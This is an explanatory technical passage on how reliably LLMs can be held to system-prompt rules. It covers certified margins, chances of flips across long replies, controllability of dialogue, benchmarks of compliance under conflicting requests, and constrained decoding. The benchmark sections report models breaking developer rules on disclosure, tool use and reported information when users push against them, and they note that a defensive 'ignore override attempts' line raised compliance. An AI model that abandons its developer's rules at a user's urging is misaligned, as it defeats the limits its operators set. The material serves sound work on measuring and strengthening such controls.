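Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify the model's own scores without voting, but only against the weaker threat of random changes to a prompt. Their certificates also allow some of those changes to cause errors. They tested the base versions of Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B on classification tasks in which the first generated token is the answer.

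Random changes to a prompt can shift a model's scores in a consistent direction. A model contains many nonlinear steps, so its average output on changed prompts can differ from its output on the original. One common step replaces negative numbers with zero. An input of 0 gives an output of 0, but if random changes move the input to 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average input is still 0 while the average output is 0.5. Making the model less sensitive to each change reduces the spread of the scores but may leave this average shift in place.

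A certificate must therefore allow for both the average shift and the spread around it. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that, for any distribution, at most 10% of outcomes are more than 3.16 standard deviations from the average. Suppose an answer has a margin of 2.0, and random typing errors reduce the margin by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. In at least 90% of cases, the reduction is at most 0.5 + 3.16 × 0.4 ≈ 1.76, so the answer stays first.

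Zhou and colleagues certified examples in this way with an allowed failure rate of 10%. "Format" changes altered the layout of the prompt template, and "text" changes added typos, markup or unusual Unicode characters. The researchers also tried to correct the model by predicting each logit's shift with a linear formula and subtracting it.

| Model | Format changes: certified | Format, after correction | Text changes: certified | Text, after correction |
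|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

The correction increased the certified share in every case, but it usually reduced accuracy on unchanged prompts. For text changes, the average relative drop in this accuracy was 16.4% for Llama, 12.8% for Olmo and 1.1% for Qwen. The higher certified shares apply only to the corrected model.

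The rates also depend on which tasks the researchers chose. They kept only tasks on which the model did well with clean prompts but lost more than one percentage point of accuracy when the prompts changed. Tasks that the changes barely affected might have had higher certified rates.

The corrected model needs only one pass per prompt, but the researchers must first measure how random changes shift the scores. For each task they used 200 examples, with 200 changed versions of each. They also needed access to the model's weights and, for tasks with more than two possible answers, usually the correct answers. The average shift and spread are estimated from samples, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are and on whether future changes resemble the sampled ones.

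In the tests, the models correctly answered almost all changed versions of the certified examples, well above the required 90%. The guarantee is therefore conservative for the kinds of changes the researchers sampled. It does not protect against someone who tries 200 typing errors and keeps one that works, because up to 20 of them could flip the answer without violating the guarantee.

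## Steering a model by prompt across a whole conversation

A developer who writes a system prompt usually wants the model never to produce certain kinds of text, whatever the user writes and however long the conversation lasts, and rarely cares exactly which token comes next. The gap condition still applies, but to the gap between two groups of tokens instead of two single tokens.

### The set margin

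In a context $c$, let $P(c)$ be the tokens that the developer's rules permit next and $F(c)$ the tokens they forbid. The set margin is the best permitted token's logit minus the best forbidden token's:

$$M(c) = \max_{i \in P(c)} z_i - \max_{j \in F(c)} z_j$$

Under greedy decoding, the next token is one the rules allow exactly when the set margin is positive. A system prompt therefore gives reliable control over a stated set of contexts if the set margin is positive at every step of every reply in all of them.

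McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, include tests in which the system prompt forbids a word, such as "example", and the user asks for "a couple of examples". Suppose the reply so far is "Here is one" and the leading tokens have these invented logits:

| Token | Logit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| " case" | 6.0 | permitted |
| " instance" | 5.9 | permitted |
| " example" | 3.0 | forbidden |

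The ordinary logit margin is 0.1, so the half-margin rule guarantees that " case" stays first only if every logit moves by less than 0.05. The set margin is 3.0, so the rule also guarantees that a permitted token stays first if every logit moves by less than 1.5. A rounding error might swap " case" and " instance", but both are permitted.

The swap is harmless only if the rest of the reply is safe after either word, since the new word becomes part of the context. For every context in the stated set, the set must therefore also include each context produced by adding a permitted token the model might emit or a message the user might send. Any list of test prompts would leave most of this set untested.

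The forbidden tokens also change as the reply grows. If the model can spell the banned word as " ex" and "ample", then "ample" becomes forbidden after " ex". A violation of a rule about meaning, such as a ban on disparaging competitors, may not happen at any single token.

Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by comparing complete replies. They write one reply that follows the policy and one that violates it, then subtract the violating reply's average log-probability per token from the compliant reply's. In one case, a user asks for the last four digits of a client's social security number. The compliant reply is a refusal, and the violating one gives four digits.

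They then remove or add sentences in the prompt, one at a time, to find which ones raise this margin. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the resulting edits raised the margin in all five test cases, each with five held-out questions. In the privacy case, deleting a sentence that stressed urgency and strengthening the policy statements raised it by 14.41. If this were a per-token average, the likelihood ratio would have changed 1.8-million-fold for each token. That is implausibly large for two ordinary English sentences, so 14.41 may be a total over all the tokens.

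Even a large margin between two chosen replies doesn't show that the model will comply. The model might rank the polite refusal above the sentence containing the digits, but rank a third reply, the digits alone, above both. The set margin avoids this problem by comparing the highest-ranked permitted option with the highest-ranked forbidden one. This comparison is easy for tokens but impractical for all possible replies.

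### Small risks over many tokens

If each token has a chance $q$ of flipping, and flips are independent, the chance of at least one flip in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

| Chance of a flip per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Even if each token survives 99.9% of the time, a 1,000-token reply is more likely than not to change somewhere. After the first change, the later tokens have a different context, so the original margins no longer apply.

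Assuming that tokens flip independently is convenient but unrealistic, because near-ties tend to occur at the same kinds of places in a text. Without that assumption, an average flip rate of 0.1% per token doesn't determine how many replies change. In 1,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each, every reply could contain exactly one flip, or one reply could contain all 1,000 flips and the other 999 none. With or without independence, the chance of at least one flip in a reply is at most the sum of the chances for its individual tokens. For this bound to guarantee a chance below 1% over 1,000 tokens, the average chance per token must be below 0.001%.

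Most flips may not matter to the developer. If only one flip in 1,000 replaces a permitted token with a forbidden one, a per-token flip rate of 0.1% gives about a 0.1% chance of such a flip in a 1,000-token reply. This estimate holds only if the flip rate also stays the same after harmless flips change the direction of the reply.

Sampling adds a risk even when nothing perturbs the model. Suppose that at every step a permitted token leads the only forbidden one by 7 logits, and no other token has a noticeable probability. Greedy decoding never emits the forbidden token, even after a change that moves every logit by less than 3.5. Sampling at temperature 1 picks the forbidden token with probability $1/(1 + e^7)$, or 0.09%, at each step. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one violation is 60%. At temperature 2, the chance at each step rises to 2.9%.

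The forbidden tokens can also have a high combined probability even when the set margin is large. If 100 forbidden tokens each trailed by 7 logits, the margin would still be 7, but sampling at temperature 1 would pick one of them 8.4% of the time. A developer who uses sampling therefore needs a limit on the forbidden tokens' combined probability. Some software discards unlikely tokens before sampling, which can restore the guarantee. For example, a 1% cut-off would remove all the forbidden tokens in both temperature-1 examples.

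### How a change passes through a chain of reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives a change to the prompt many steps in which to grow or fade. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, study this with a simplified model. At each step, a function takes the previous internal state and the question, both as vectors, and returns a new state. They assume that changing the state by a distance $d$ and the question by a distance $\lVert\delta\rVert$ changes the next state by at most $\gamma d + C\lVert\delta\rVert$, where $\gamma$ and $C$ are constants. After $K$ steps, they show, the difference between the two runs is at most

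$$\left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(1-\gamma^K\right)\right)\lVert\delta\rVert$$

where $A$ is the largest possible difference after the first step, divided by $\lVert\delta\rVert$.

If $\gamma$ is below 1, each step shrinks the differences carried over from the previous step. But each step also uses the altered question again, which adds a new difference, so the bound approaches $C\lVert\delta\rVert/(1-\gamma)$ rather than zero as the number of steps grows. If the final answer survives any difference up to $R$, the theory guarantees it for chains of any length only when the change to the question is at most $R(1-\gamma)/C$. $R$ depends on the margin by which the answer leads.

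The bound grows with more steps under Wang and colleagues' own assumption, although they claim that it shrinks. Both runs start from the same state, so the first step can produce a difference of at most $C\lVert\delta\rVert$, and $A$ is therefore at most $C$. This makes $A$ smaller than the limit $C/(1-\gamma)$ whenever $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so the bound rises towards the limit. With $A = C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the factor in front of $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two and 1.875 after three, and it approaches 2.

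The upper limit can rise without the actual differences rising. The researchers tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, using many prompts for each question. They used normalized entropy, which is zero when every prompt produces the same answer, to measure how much the answers varied. When they instructed the models to reason in 1 to 16 steps, the variation fell as the number of steps increased and then levelled off.

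The levelling off fits the theory, in which no number of steps removes the effect completely. The theory doesn't explain the fall, which may have the same cause as the irrelevant-text results, where reasoning also made answers more stable.

The theory leaves out the step at which the model picks a token. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the internal state can change which one the model picks, and the next step then starts from a different token. No fixed $\gamma$ below 1 describes this jump, so the result is more useful as an account of how errors can accumulate than as a guarantee for a written chain of reasoning.

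### Dialogue as a control process

*GenCtrl*, a paper from researchers at Apple, uses control theory to study whole conversations. Each conversation starts from an opening context, and the user's messages are the inputs that steer it. A program measures each reply, for example by its length or by a formality score from 0 to 1. An outcome is reachable from an opening if some sequence of permitted messages produces it. The controllable set contains the outcomes reachable from every opening or, in the looser version used in the experiments, from at least 90% of them.

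Nobody can try every message, so the researchers draw messages at random from a chosen distribution and record which outcomes appear. Suppose there are $N$ possible outcomes, and consider those that occur with probability at least $p$. A single conversation misses a given one of these with probability at most $1 - p$, and $m$ conversations all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any of them is at most $N$ times that. To keep it below $\delta$, it is enough that

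$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

With 10 outcomes, a threshold $p$ of 0.05 and a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.05, the second term is ln(0.005) / ln(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 conversations are enough. The bound does not depend on the model's internals. In a check on Gemma3-4B, about 40 samples would have been enough, compared with the 104 required by the bound.

This covers one opening context. To estimate the controllable set, the researchers repeat the procedure for $k$ randomly chosen openings and keep the outcomes that appear for all of them. With an error allowance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta_C$ for this second stage, they need

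$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of openings from which an outcome may be unreachable. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1, $\epsilon$ to 0.05 and $\delta_C$ to 0.025 gives 64 openings. Each opening also needs a stricter $\delta$ than before, because an error in any of the 64 would spoil the result. For 95% confidence overall, with 10 outcomes and a $p$ of 0.05, each opening needs 198 conversations, or about 12,700 in total.

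The researchers gave three small models deliberately simple tasks in conversations of up to five turns. They asked for text with a given formality, a string of 1 to 10 characters, a sentence with a given average word length, or an even or odd number. On the formality task, an automatic message after each wrong reply gave the requested score and the reply's actual score. The table shows the share of possible outcomes that the controllable set covered when the first message included five worked examples.

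| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | not full | 100% | 100% |
| String length | below 80% | below 80% | 80% |
| Average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd number | not full | 100% | not full |

Without the examples, none of the three models was fully controllable on formality within five turns. Larger versions of Qwen3 did better, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores picked at random.

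Feedback did not always help. In one conversation, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for a formality of 96.31%, and it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. After the automatic message that this was too formal, the model replaced "at once" with "immediately", then with "without delay", and finally went back to "at once". The score never fell below 99.6%.

Full coverage is also different from doing what the user asks. If a model wrote seven characters when asked for three, and three when asked for seven, both lengths would still be reachable. Conversely, SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but the task was not controllable, because being right on average doesn't ensure that both outcomes are reachable from 90% of openings. This probably also explains why the paper describes Gemma3-4B's calibration on this task as almost perfect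 but reports in its appendix that the model was not fully controllable.

For a developer who wants to rule something out, the guarantee's largest omission is rare outcomes. With a $p$ of 0.05, it does not cover an outcome that occurs in 1% of conversations, and a sample of 104 conversations would miss such an outcome 35% of the time. If the only two outcomes are "safe" and "unsafe", and the unsafe one occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the formula requires about 369,000 conversations from each opening to detect it with 95% confidence.

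The guarantee also depends on how the researchers chose the messages and openings, and they warn that it does not transfer to other choices. It does not cover a user who writes unusual messages. It also does not ensure that a rule holds at every turn, because the method measures what a conversation can reach and not everything it passes through on the way.

*Taming AI Bots* argues, much more broadly, that a skilled user could steer a well-trained chatbot to any meaning. It counts a sentence as meaningful if someone could assemble or complete it from text found on the internet, which includes false and illogical statements but excludes random strings. A model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input leads to it almost certainly within a finite number of steps. The paper argues that well-trained chatbots meet this standard.

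That argument rests on a postulate about how well-trained models behave, and the paper describes itself as a provisional first attempt. One of its theorems gives a sufficient condition for controlling the last few tokens of the context. The condition is that, with everything else fixed, each choice of token at one particular position leads to a different next token, and together these choices produce every token in the vocabulary. This is the opposite of stability, because replacing the token at that position would always change the next token.

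The two papers are compatible, because a suitable message may exist for every meaning even if ordinary requests often fail to produce a sentence of the right length. But if users could steer a model to any meaning, no system prompt could reliably forbid a particular meaning. A developer needs the model to follow the system prompt even when the user's request conflicts with it.

### How well models follow system prompts

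McCauley and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer tested models in 499 scenarios where the system prompt set a rule and a single user message asked for something that conflicted with it. Across 32 model configurations, the models followed the rule in 84.6% of cases on average. They passed 96.6% of the time in matching scenarios without a conflict, so most of the failures came from the conflict rather than a general inability to do the task.

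GPT 5.4 had the highest average of the 12 models in the paper's main comparison, at 98.3%, followed by Gemma 4 31B at 95.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.1%. Qwen 3 235B had the lowest, at 60.4%. The type of rule mattered as well:

| What the system prompt restricts | Average compliance, 32 configurations |
|---|---|
| Topics and opinions | 93.8% |
| How the model may use a permitted tool | 91.5% |
| Format, language and wording | 84.5% |
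| Accuracy and completeness of reported information | 84.5% |
| Disclosure of information | 82.0% |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% |

The wording of the rule also had a large effect. On 99 comparable scenarios, compliance averaged 78.3% when the system prompt only stated the rule, and 93.2% when it also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Adding a scripted refusal for the model to give brought the average down to 85.0%. But to pass, the model then had to use the script as well as follow the rule, so the drop doesn't show that it broke the original rule more often.

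Each of these tests lasted one user turn. If a 98.3% pass rate applied independently to each of 50 turns with a conflict, 42% of conversations would finish without a violation. But failures cluster on particular rules, so this figure would probably be higher for a developer with an easy rule and lower for one with a hard rule.

Placing an instruction in the system prompt does not always give it priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicting instructions about formatting, wording and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user's message, and for others the placement made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and a simple linear formula applied to its internal state could predict which instruction it would follow. Shifting that state in a suitable direction raised genuine compliance with the system prompt from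 13.2% to 53.0%. This experiment covered only four conflicts in one model, but it suggests that the model can represent the conflict internally and still follow the user over the developer.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which the user set rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" and then asked unrelated questions. It tested 11 models and counted a reply as successful only if it obeyed every rule in force.

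| How the user introduced the rules | Average drop in accuracy, first to last turn |
|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% |

The last figure partly reflects a harder task, because the first turn had one rule and the final turn had three. When the user replaced a rule, accuracy returned to about its initial level but then often fell faster than before. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite performed best, but its accuracy still fell by up to 12% with a single rule and 40% when the rules accumulated.

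Some of the decline may have occurred because the software dropped the oldest text, which could include the rule itself, when a conversation outgrew a model's context limit. This can't explain the whole effect, because accuracy still fell by 27% in another version of the test, where the user added or replaced rules at random and every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

In a separate check, the automatic judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of replies that obeyed a rule but missed fewer than 2% of violations. These errors would lower the scores overall, but they wouldn't by themselves make the scores fall from turn to turn.

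Canaverde and colleagues placed the rules in user messages, so their results are only indirect evidence about system prompts. Models may follow a rule more reliably when it is in the system prompt, since developers train many models to give system prompts priority. Still, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two earlier benchmarks, LIFBench and LongGenBench, that found the same general pattern, with models following instructions less reliably as the context grew longer and the instructions more complex.

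None of these studies measured set margins. They show how often the margin was in effect negative at some point in a reply, but not how close the successful replies came to failing.

### Blocking forbidden tokens

Software can also enforce a rule without relying on the model to follow it. In constrained decoding, a program sets the logits of the tokens forbidden at each step to minus infinity. Their probabilities become zero, so neither greedy decoding nor sampling can pick them. The set margin is then infinite in every context, provided at least one permitted token remains.

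This works when a program can check the rule one token at a time. It can force a reply to be either "approve" or "deny", or keep a banned word from appearing. It can't check whether "approve" is the right decision. If a model gives " refuse" a probability of 0.999, and the rules permit only " approve" at 0.0006 and " deny" at 0.0004, the software will emit " approve" under greedy decoding because of a small difference between two very unlikely tokens.

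A program that bans " example" doesn't stop the model from giving examples without using that word. Blocking the word may be all the developer wants, but a ban on disparaging competitors would require a program that can recognize disparagement, and such a program can also make mistakes.

Prompting and blocking therefore suit different rules. In the HiddenLayer tests, models obeyed a system prompt that forbade all tool use only 53.2% of the time. Ordinary software could enforce that rule completely by refusing to run any tool. When the user asked models to leave out required details from a record, they still included those details in 68.7% of cases. A list of forbidden tokens would be little help there, because the violation is an omission.

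When a developer relies on a prompt, token probabilities show how much room for error there is. If a service returns every token's probability at temperature 1, the developer can calculate the set margin exactly, as the difference between two log-probabilities. If it returns only the few most likely tokens, the developer can still calculate a lower limit. For example, a service might return five tokens, none of them forbidden, where the top token is permitted and has a probability of 0.90 and the fifth has a probability of 0.002. Every forbidden token then has a probability of at most 0.002, so the set margin is at least ln(0.90 / 0.002), or about 6.1. These probabilities are not enough for the method from Tang and colleagues, which requires the probability of replies that the model did not write.

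If a service returns only text, the developer can estimate the risk by sampling many times from the same context. If none of 1,000 samples of the next token is forbidden, the chance of a forbidden token at that step is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But a 0.3% chance at each of 1,000 independent steps would still put at least one forbidden token in 95% of replies.
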